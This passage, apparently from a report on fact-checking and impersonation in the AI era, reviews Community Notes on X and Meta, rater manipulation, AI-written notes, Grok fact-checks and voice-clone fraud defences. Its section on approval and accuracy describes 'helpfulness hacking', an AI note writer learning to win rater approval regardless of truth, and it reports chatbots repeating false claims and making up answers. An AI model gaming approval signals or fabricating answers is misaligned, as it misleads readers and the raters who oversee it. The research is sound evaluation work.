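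Most misleading posts never get a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 13.55% of the posts for which contributors proposed notes between 2021 and January 2025 ever got a helpful one. If those posts were reposted about as often as the rest, a 9% to 12% reduction in reposts of each would lower reposts of all the posts with proposed notes by between 1% and 2%. The effect on all misleading posts would be smaller still, because many of them get no proposed notes.

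X extended Community Notes to more users in stages, and a study of that expansion, which Laprevotte also cites, found only a limited reduction in overall engagement with misinformation. This fits the rough calculation above and does not contradict the studies of single posts.

A few notes that take weeks can raise the 26-hour average a great deal, so some notes may appear much sooner. Researchers who use different samples also get very different figures. The Oversight Board cites one analysis that put the average delay at 65.7 hours. Professional fact-checkers are often slower. During the 2022 midterm elections in the United States, half of their checks came out at least four days after the false story first appeared.

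Faster notes would prevent many more reposts. If a note appeared after only 40% of the reposts had happened and cut the rest by 46%, the total would fall by about 28%, three times as much as in the first example.

Delays and missing notes matter most in a crisis. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes an analysis by the think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the summer 2024 riots in Britain and failed to reduce the harm from false information. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined about false election claims on X in 2024 never got enough agreement to appear.

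Those missing notes are partly a result of the design. If one political camp benefits from a false claim, its members may refuse to rate any correction as helpful, and the algorithm is meant to withhold notes that only one camp likes. It can't distinguish a biased note from an accurate one that one camp doesn't want to hear.

### Notes that disappear

A note can disappear after X has shown it to the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10%, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

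The researchers used past ratings to work out who usually agreed with each note's author. When a note appeared, the number of ratings rose sharply. People who usually agreed with the author mostly added positive ratings, and people who usually disagreed added negative ones. The researchers then estimated what would have happened without this change, and concluded that opponents' negative ratings explained a substantial part of the disappearances.

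Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by influential users. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones. Some of these notes may have been removed for good reason, because a larger group of raters can notice mistakes that early raters made. The ratings alone can't show how many of the notes that disappeared were accurate.

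A disappearing note could confuse the Kingston family. The aunt might see a note saying the airport clip is fake, and the nephew might open the same post the next day and find the note gone. He could easily take that as a sign that the clip is real.

### Synthetic images and video

There is much less evidence about how notes perform on synthetic images and video. The algorithm's design suggests that they should do best on fakes that nobody has a political reason to defend. Liberals and conservatives have little reason to disagree about whether sharks were swimming in a Jamaican hotel's pool, and a clip showing this received a note. They have much more reason to disagree about a fake recording of a candidate, so a note on it would be less likely to appear and, if it did, more likely to be lost later.

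Raters are also no better than other people at recognising a deepfake by eye, so even a thousand of their guesses would not help the family much. A note is much stronger if it links to evidence raters can check, such as the creator's own admission that the video is synthetic or a report from someone who visited the airport.

Copies are another difficulty, because people who make synthetic clips often post them from many accounts. X lets its most successful contributors write notes about an image or video itself, so that the note can also appear on other posts with the same image or video. To qualify, contributors need a good record of getting notes published, which includes having had at least 4% of all their notes published.

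Meta's system can also carry a note to copies. According to *Community Notes* (2026), the company's guide to the feature, when software finds identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs on those too. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that notes are too slow for this kind of content because every copy has to go through the whole process again. Meta's guide suggests that this is too strong, though contributors still have to agree. Neither approach helps much if someone uses AI to generate a different fake airport for every account.

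Many synthetic clips also circulate in places where notes can't appear. Meta doesn't allow notes on private posts, private messages or advertisements, including the AI-generated ads that American campaigns ran on its platforms in 2026. A note under the airport clip on Facebook would reach the family's WhatsApp group only if a relative saw it and passed it on.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta built its version of Community Notes from X's open-source code and launched it in the United States in 2025. Contributors must be over 18, have had an account for more than six months, and submit 10 ratings before their opinions count. Every note needs a link to a source. As on X, a published note can still disappear during its first two weeks, after which Meta locks it.

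Meta's old fact-checking programme informed readers and reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The notes that replaced it inform readers but don't affect how widely Meta's recommendations spread a post. They can still reduce sharing if readers decide not to pass a post on.

Early figures from Meta resembled those from X. By the summer of 2025 about 70,000 people had written around 15,000 notes, and Meta had published only about 6% of them. In September 2026 Meta announced that its 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July.

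Mündges treats the 50,000 as published notes and compares them with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried Meta's fact-checking labels in 2025. The comparison exaggerates how much more checking the professionals did, because once they have rated one post, Meta's software can label thousands of copies, and each copy counts towards the total. But the labels also help readers of those copies, and notes have not matched that benefit.

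Meta is now testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where contributors can sign up but the public can't yet see any notes. It says it will end professional fact-checking in these countries once it is confident that notes work well. Mündges points out that Meta didn't specify in its announcement how many notes it would need to publish, or how quickly, for the test to count as a success.

In March 2026, the Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries that are at war or have a history of large disinformation networks. It also advised leaving out repressive countries until Meta could show that it was able to protect contributors' identities. In its reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta agreed to adopt part of the recommendation and to keep the Board informed about the criteria it uses.

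TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. YouTube has also announced a version, but Indicator reported in 2025 that it was too small to notice in ordinary use. Truong and colleagues note that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to the data, so almost everything known about how well notes work comes from X.

### How organised raters can suppress a note

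An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim on X about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a note correcting it gained helpful status after about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

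The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but it isn't proof. Almost a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, often after opponents see them.

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to find out how many dishonest raters the algorithm can tolerate. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each note a true level of helpfulness so they could tell when the algorithm made a mistake. They matched the number and mix of ratings to X's real data, then ran X's own code on the simulated ratings.

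The algorithm made many mistakes even in simulations where everyone was honest. In most of these, it left more than 40% of the notes that deserved publication unpublished. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published weren't helpful enough to qualify. These results can be consistent with the 98% accuracy of the vaccine notes, because an accurate note can still fall short of the simulation's standard for helpfulness.

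The researchers then added raters who marked good notes as unhelpful if the notes leaned a particular way. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm suppressed every good note they targeted and treated other notes much as before. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters acting this way could suppress nearly all the notes they targeted.

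X's filter for unreliable raters removes people unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the final results. The filter worked well against a few dishonest raters, but a larger group could change the final results. Its members then appeared reliable because their ratings matched the results they had caused.

The simulated raters were trying to suppress every good note on one side, and five percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be almost 58,000 people. Suppressing a single note can take far fewer, because it may have only a few dozen ratings. Laprevotte estimated that one established account could suppress 24.4% of published notes by adding a single rating to each, because so many notes are only just over the threshold. Five such accounts could suppress 66.4%.

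These estimates cover only the core of X's system, and its other defences may stop some of the attacks. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could also make weak notes appear to have broad support. X has since introduced measures against this. All these defences depend partly on X's ability to tell when one person controls several accounts.

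### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte has proposed a rule that would publish more notes and make them harder to suppress. The rule keeps the algorithm's estimates of each rater's viewpoint and generosity, but instead of applying a threshold to iₙ, it compares each new note with notes that X has already judged.

The rule looks at four things in each of the two camps: the strength of support for the note, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with strong views. That makes eight measures. It publishes a note if all of these conditions hold:

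- The note does at least as well on all eight measures as at least five notes that X has already published.
- No note that X has rejected does at least as well as the new one on all eight.
- Total support reaches a minimum equal to about eight typical ratings.
- The note would still pass if one more person in either camp opposed it as strongly as the rule allows.

Suppose the airport note has strong support from both camps but too few ratings to reach an iₙ of 0.40. It can appear without waiting for more ratings if X has already published five notes with weaker support, stronger opposition and no more raters than this one. Under this rule, an additional supporting rating can never count against the note, as it can under X's formula.

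Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using the ratings they had received at the time. X published 91,670 of these notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including about three-quarters of the ones X published and 35,945 that X did not. If X used the rule alongside its existing system, it would publish about 15% of proposed notes instead of 11%.

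The added notes were of reasonable quality. X sometimes asks randomly selected contributors to rate a note, which gives a fairer sample than people who happened to see the post. These contributors rated the added notes favourably 85.8% of the time, against 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all the notes X published. For notes that both systems would publish, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average is higher because a few very slow notes would gain much more time than the rest.

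X could make published notes harder to suppress by using both systems together. One established account could then suppress 5.6% of them instead of 24.4%. But bad notes would be easier to publish, because a note would need to satisfy only one of the two systems. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

A stricter version of the rule reduces the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it adds only 19,927 notes and saves a median of about ten minutes. X would have to decide whether missing an accurate note about the airport is worse than publishing a false one. A false note might do more harm, because X would be telling readers that people who usually disagree had found it helpful.

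Laprevotte also ran the test offline, replaying old ratings without showing the added notes to anyone. Chuai and colleagues found that opponents start rating a note much more negatively once it appears. Even in the replay, 34% of the notes that the rule added before X locked their status no longer passed when Laprevotte included later ratings. In real use, publishing a note earlier would also give opponents more time to vote it down before the two weeks ended.

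## Do AI tools strengthen human checking or replace it?

Laprevotte's rule would publish more notes without asking people for more ratings. X has pursued a similar goal by letting AI write notes, which people then rate in the usual way. The first AI writer began writing notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later X was displaying 86% more helpful notes a day. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and its chatbot Grok. The paper mostly describes their own system, the Community Writer, which produces most of the AI notes.

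### How the Community Writer works

Other people can also run AI note writers, if those AI writers first pass tests on 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must contain working links, almost none may be abusive, and a model that predicts how raters will react must give enough of them a good score. None of these tests checks whether the notes are true. X then bases each writer's daily limit on its success rate, which is the number of notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

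The Community Writer starts with posts for which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true. A model estimates each post's chance of getting a helpful note from its text, its author's history and how many people are sharing it. Posts that few people see are poor candidates, because a note effectively needs about ten ratings to succeed.

Two versions of Grok then search the web and X to research the remaining posts. X trained one of them using data on what people had found helpful. Either version can decide that a post doesn't need a note. Otherwise, it writes up to three drafts, and another model picks the better ones.

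Three more models test whether a draft should be rejected. One predicts whether raters will find it helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. The third examines screenshots of the post and of the draft's sources. For example, if a draft says that a video of a ruined airport is old footage, the source has to show exactly the same footage.

Once a note is up for rating, software checks its ratings every minute. If the note seems very likely to fail, the software can delete it after only three ratings, so other raters don't have to read it.

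In four weeks of June 2026, the largest of X's lists of doubted posts held about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer selected about 117,000 of them as worth attempting, drafted notes on 77,000 and submitted notes on 9,000. Notes on 946 posts were rated helpful.

Over the same four weeks, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, but used only 22% of the ratings. Everyone else therefore used almost four times as many ratings per helpful note. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

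Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. But they suggest that people saw the AI notes, found them helpful and decided not to propose alternatives. If so, some AI notes replaced notes that people would have written.

A rough calculation also suggests that people now write fewer helpful notes. Suppose X displayed 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived and 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, the other 89 or so came from people and other AI writers, so people's output would have fallen by more than a tenth. This doesn't show that AI caused the fall, since volunteers were already losing interest before AI writers arrived.

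### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The comparison was unfair to the AI, though, because it could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings.

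Individual raters favoured the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. Raters scored the AI note higher in 16% of comparisons and the human note higher in 13%.

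Raters' reasons are more informative than their scores. They praised the sources in 58% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51% for human notes. In less favourable ratings, they called AI notes argumentative or biased 15% of the time, compared with 22% for human notes. But they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24% and 23%). They also complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed, in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

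*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the Washington think tank R Street, found that AI notes were also more likely to be displayed. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the notes from 24 AI accounts and 8.9% of human notes. However, the report compared notes on different posts. AI writers can pick posts where a note is likely to succeed, and X's limits reward them for doing so, while people write about whatever they like.

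About 18% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, as Wack and Warren explain in *Fact-check? True!* (2026). Excluding them raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8% and closes about a fifth of the gap.

R Street reports that AI writers marked 39% of their notes as dealing with manipulated media, while human writers marked 13% of theirs. R Street thinks this probably reflects a natural advantage in detecting such media, but the label records only what the writer believed. In Li and Bakker's test, AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The AI writer in that test had no tools for reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, or for reading hidden watermarks.

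X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, experienced contributors have been able to flag a post and have Grok draft a "collaborative note", which it revises as others rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May.

People's suggestions improved the notes. Grok acted on 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, but very few reached the public.

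| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Collaborative notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| R Street, 24 AI accounts, different posts | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| De and colleagues, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The main obstacle seems to be a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Some people may not want to help, since about 5% of the suggestions were objections to the use of AI. Still, three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so better participation could extend the system's coverage.

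### Approval and accuracy

Shortly before X allowed AI to write Community Notes, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI can safely write notes as long as only people decide which ones to show. They reason that people trust notes because of who rates them. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

Raters on X have stopped some obvious mistakes in AI-written notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes how raters blocked an AI note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president. They also never approved an AI note claiming that an MSNBC video of a Boston protest in October 2025 was from 2017. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the false claim in a post he later deleted.

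Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that raters approve of, whether or not the notes are accurate. Raters usually prefer accurate notes, but they also like a calm tone and a familiar source, which a false note can have too. The Community Writer could be especially prone to this because it uses predicted or actual approval to choose posts, train one of its writers, reject drafts and delete notes.

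Suppose 10% of proposed notes are wrong, and raters approve 30% of the accurate ones and 6% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the published notes will be wrong. Now suppose an AI writer learns to make its wrong notes as appealing as its accurate ones, so raters approve 30% of both. Then 10% of its published notes will be wrong. Human raters still make every decision. The writer seems to have improved, because its approval rate has risen from 27.6% to 30%.

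A few systems now write so many of the notes that one flaw could affect a large share of them. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The previous autumn, Columbia Journalism Review put the share from eight such accounts at 5% to 10%. Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer uses several accounts, so X probably runs some of the eight. If those accounts use similar versions of Grok, they may make the same mistakes.

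People who write notes can also repeat those mistakes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's account on X. A rater who checks an AI note by asking Grok may be using a model closely related to the one that wrote the note, in which case agreement between the two adds little evidence.

None of these studies checked whether the notes were true. The medical review that judged 98% of its sample of vaccine notes accurate was published before X allowed AI to write notes. *GitSearch* (2026), which tested a note-writing system outside the platform, used an AI model to judge the system's notes against human notes that raters had found helpful. This measures how closely the system's notes resemble ones people had already approved, so it can't reveal mistakes those people missed.

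Specialists could settle much of the dispute by judging a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them. The sample should cover notes on similar posts, including breaking news, where the truth often becomes clear only later. If AI notes won more approval each year but specialists found no fewer errors, that would be good evidence that the AI writers were learning to please raters. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they plant small factual errors in good notes and count how many raters notice. They could measure shared mistakes by giving several AI writers the same posts and counting how often the writers get the same ones wrong.

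### Asking a chatbot

People who don't want to wait for a note can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite newer figures of 57.9% and 59.3% from the same researchers, based on 188 posts. In this larger sample, the fact-checkers disagreed with one another nearly as often as Grok disagreed with them. Many of the posts must therefore have been hard to classify, so Grok's 42% disagreement rate can't be treated as an error rate.

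Those figures tell us little about synthetic media, because only about 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data, from early 2026, asked whether an image or video was authentic. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the Middle East conflict that year, Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. At other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh, so its success depended partly on checking that people had already done.

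Users often can't tell what an AI tool's answer is based on. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

One advantage of Grok over Community Notes is that it can publicly confirm that a post is true. Among the questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% to be true. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in this sample, but X's rules kept all of those notes from public view. A correct answer from Grok could therefore help someone who wrongly doubts genuine storm footage.

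Chatbots can also repeat the falsehood a user asks about. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

A chatbot's usefulness also depends on how often it makes up an answer when it doesn't have one. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If one makes up answers to 60% of the other 30 and the second does so for only 10%, the first will give 18 wrong answers and the second will give three. The difference matters most for questions like the Kingston family's, because there may be no reliable report for a chatbot to find in the first hours after a storm. Indicator advises against trusting Grok for a single check on fast-moving news or images of conflict, even though it may be right more often than wrong overall.

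Grok's answers are quick, but few people see them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Grok typically replied in under three minutes, and the median reply had 44 views. For 86% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

A person who gets an answer from Grok in three minutes has less reason to request or write a Community Note. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict Community Notes activity without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly lower than predicted.

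Three months is a short period from which to predict a trend, and Grok's launch may have coincided with other changes. Volunteers may have been getting tired, for instance, and Indicator has reported signs of this. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people were using chatbots instead, but say their data don't show that Grok caused the drop.

Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether the post later got a note request or a helpful note. They conclude that the two systems complement each other. But they looked only at posts that someone had already asked Grok about. If some contributors had stopped writing notes altogether, there would be fewer notes across all posts, and this comparison would not show the drop.

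X could find out whether Grok replaces Community Notes by hiding Grok from a random group of users for a few weeks and counting how many notes they request, write and rate. Outside researchers might get weaker evidence by studying periods of high demand, when X limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers, according to Wack and Warren. If Grok replaces notes, people who lose access to it should request more notes than subscribers do.

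### Tools for a family's group chat

In a private WhatsApp group like the Kingston family's, the aunt could forward the airport clip to a tipline. Software can compare a forwarded clip with material fact-checkers have already examined and, if it matches, send back their finding. If nothing matches, a person has to check the clip, which takes much longer.

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) examines a WhatsApp tipline that operated during India's 2019 general election. People sent it much of the most popular content in large public groups, and most of that content reached the tipline before it appeared in those groups. A tipline can therefore give fact-checkers early warning about a popular clip, but it is less useful for a newly generated clip that only a few families have seen.

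A correction sent by WhatsApp can change what people know and do, at least when it comes from an organisation they trust. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with a civil society group in Zimbabwe that sent messages about COVID-19 to 27,000 subscribers at randomly varied times. Among 864 people who answered a survey, the messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations. Answers to an indirect question also suggested that 30 percentage points fewer people were breaking lockdown rules. This is a surprisingly large effect for a few messages, and people who hadn't subscribed might have paid less attention.

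Some clips need a forensic specialist. An alliance of fact-checking organisations set up India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit in 2024 to take suspicious audio and video through a WhatsApp tipline. Its staff run the material through several detectors and consult outside experts on difficult cases.

Experts can't always determine whether a recording is authentic. In 2023 the news site Rest of World asked specialists to examine two recordings in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the recordings were fabricated. The specialists concluded that one was authentic but couldn't reach a firm conclusion about the other.

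Finding out where a clip came from is often easier. A reverse image search on a few frames could have exposed the Hurricane Melissa videos that showed earlier storms. A newly generated clip has no older original, but the search may still lead to the account that first posted it, where the post may still have an AI label.

AI can also help people word a correction. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Americans who disagreed about gun control discussed it online in pairs. An AI assistant offered some of them more considerate ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but nobody's views on gun control changed much. Similar help might encourage the young people in Delhi who were afraid of offending their elders to correct them, though it may improve family relations more than it changes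 anyone's beliefs.

If the cousin in Kingston uses an AI assistant to write her message, she should keep the details that make it worth reading, such as having driven past the airport at ten that morning and seen the terminal standing. Her own wording might also work better, since Li and Bakker found that their AI's notes were about a third longer than human notes and harder to read.

### Which work to give to AI

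For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers. Many wanted AI to help write notes but not to publish them without human oversight. The researchers propose that AI should sort incoming posts and help with drafts, while volunteers handle simple claims and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones.

The sorting is risky. One fact-checker complained that platforms build their AI in one part of the world and that it misunderstands questions from elsewhere. Such a system could wrongly classify a dangerous local rumour as harmless and never send it to a professional. Bozkurt and colleagues' plan lets volunteers send claims directly to professionals, which would catch some of these mistakes if the volunteers know the area.

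AI is safest in tasks where a person can quickly check the result. Anyone can compare two copies of a clip or open a link to see whether it supports a note. A verdict without evidence that a video is fake is much harder to check, and people who see it before judging the video themselves may give it too much weight.

Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI attack a note while another defends it. They acknowledge that these assistants could make the same errors as the AI that wrote the note. X could reduce this risk by using models from different companies and asking people for a first rating before showing them the debate.

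X could also reserve a random sample of posts for human writers. This would keep some volunteers in practice and show how many posts that now have only AI notes would otherwise have received human ones.

In a family group, too, the relatives should ask the cousin what she can see before anyone posts a chatbot's answer. Once she has read that answer, they can't be sure how much of her reply is her own observation.

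## How can people tell that a contact is real?

The relatives can learn what the cousin sees only if she is the one who answers them. Someone could have cloned her voice or taken over her WhatsApp account. A family with no cousin in Kingston might instead turn to a neighbourhood Facebook group and find a helpful account whose owner claims to live beside the runway, but that person might not exist. A family can test a caller who claims to be their cousin against what they know about her, but they have no such knowledge of a stranger.

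### How well people recognise a cloned voice

In a test by the security company McAfee, three seconds of speech produced a voice clone with an 85% match to the speaker (cited in Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, and four let researchers clone a voice from public recordings after they ticked a box saying they had the right to.

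In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The typical listener said yes to every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, to 83% of pairs that combined a speaker with their clone, and to 11% of pairs from two people who sounded alike.

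*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends considering three possibilities when judging a voice: the same speaker, a different speaker, and synthetic speech. Suppose the family thinks a caller is equally likely to be the cousin or an impostor. By Barrington's figures, recognising her voice should make them about 90% confident that it is her (100/111) if the impostor could only be a stranger who sounds like her, but only about 55% confident (100/183) if the impostor could have a clone of her voice.

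Those listeners had never met the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well, such as partners and close friends. Evidence is limited, but *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

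Preliminary results in CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* also suggest that familiarity with a speaker can make AI-generated clips harder to detect. Among 120 listeners, accuracy on these clips was 63% for Donald Trump and about 73% for a less famous speaker. One listener concluded that the speaker must be the real Trump because he seemed like an idiot. This may not apply to families, since people feel differently about relatives than about politicians.

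People have also started to doubt genuine voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) studied 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. The two versions used different recordings, which may explain part of the fall. In a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard clips of scam-style calls and could barely tell the AI voices from the human ones. Most of them classified five of the eight human recordings as AI. A daughter who calls her mother after a real car crash may therefore struggle to convince her that the voice is not AI-generated.

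### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. Criminals in these scams often use AI to pose as investment contacts in thousands of conversations at once or to fake endorsements from celebrities and chief executives. Victims reported losing far less, just over $5 million, to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

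The totals are certainly too low. AARP's *fraud awareness survey 2026* found that only 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission. Arshad cites a Gallup survey that estimated 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025. In that survey, 12% of the scams people described involved AI. If that share applied to all 15 million, AI would have played a part in defrauding about 1.8 million people, 80 times the number of FBI complaints. Underreporting at the rate AARP found would explain only about a sevenfold difference. Victims also have to guess whether a scammer used AI, so neither the Gallup survey nor the complaints can give a reliable count.

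### Calling back and agreeing on a word

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public warning from December 2024, advises families to agree on a secret word. It also advises people who get a call from a bank or other organisation to hang up, look up its number and ring it themselves. Neither check depends on how the caller sounds, so a better voice clone doesn't defeat them.

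A call-back works because it uses a channel that the impostor probably doesn't control. The number on an incoming call proves little, because callers can fake it. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) describes a simulated scam in which people who had entered Social Security digits later said the caller ID had helped convince them. But faking a relative's number doesn't redirect calls made to it. The check works only if the family dials the number already in their address book, not a "new number" that the caller supplies.

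Relatives can check a caller's identity by asking for a code word they have agreed on. Software can clone a person's voice from a video, but the video won't contain a word she has told only to her relatives. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except code words.

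Some families already have ways to check that a caller is who they claim to be. Older Americans interviewed for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) had created code words or planned to ask a question that only a relative could answer. One planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew about the claimed emergency, then phone those people. The study did not measure whether these habits prevent losses.

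Calling someone back on their usual number fails if an impostor has taken over that number. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to another SIM card, and then receives that person's calls. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with more than 190,000 about phishing and spoofing, so this is a fairly rare crime. A hijacked WhatsApp account causes a similar problem, because replies in the chat go to the hijacker. In that case, relatives can ring the person's ordinary phone number or ask a neighbour to knock on the door.

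A code word stops being reliable if it leaks. If each of the dozen relatives has a 5% chance each year of revealing it, perhaps to a caller posing as an aunt who has forgotten it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The word is safer if only two people share it. Whoever receives a suspicious call should ask for the word and never say it first. The family should agree on it in person, since someone who has hijacked an account may be able to read their old messages.

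Panic can keep people from using either check. Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, received a call in May 2026 from a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing. The man asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and kept her following instructions for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the promised meeting place, Del Mastro phoned her and learned that she had been at work all day.

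The call that ended the fraud would have worked equally well at the start. It makes sense that the caller asked whether the mother was alone, because a second person could have phoned the daughter while the mother stayed on the line. Families can agree in advance that nobody sends money until someone has tried to reach the relative directly, as the FBI advises in its guidance on fake kidnappings. But the relative may be on a flight or have a dead battery, and a real victim may forget the family's code word. A failed check doesn't prove that the caller is an impostor, but it is a reason to try another check.

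Seeing several familiar people at once does not replace these checks. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had suspected a phishing attempt but put his doubts aside because he recognised the people on the call. They seemed to confirm one another, but the same criminals had faked them all. Ringing one colleague on a known number would have given him a separate source.

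### One person with a thousand accounts

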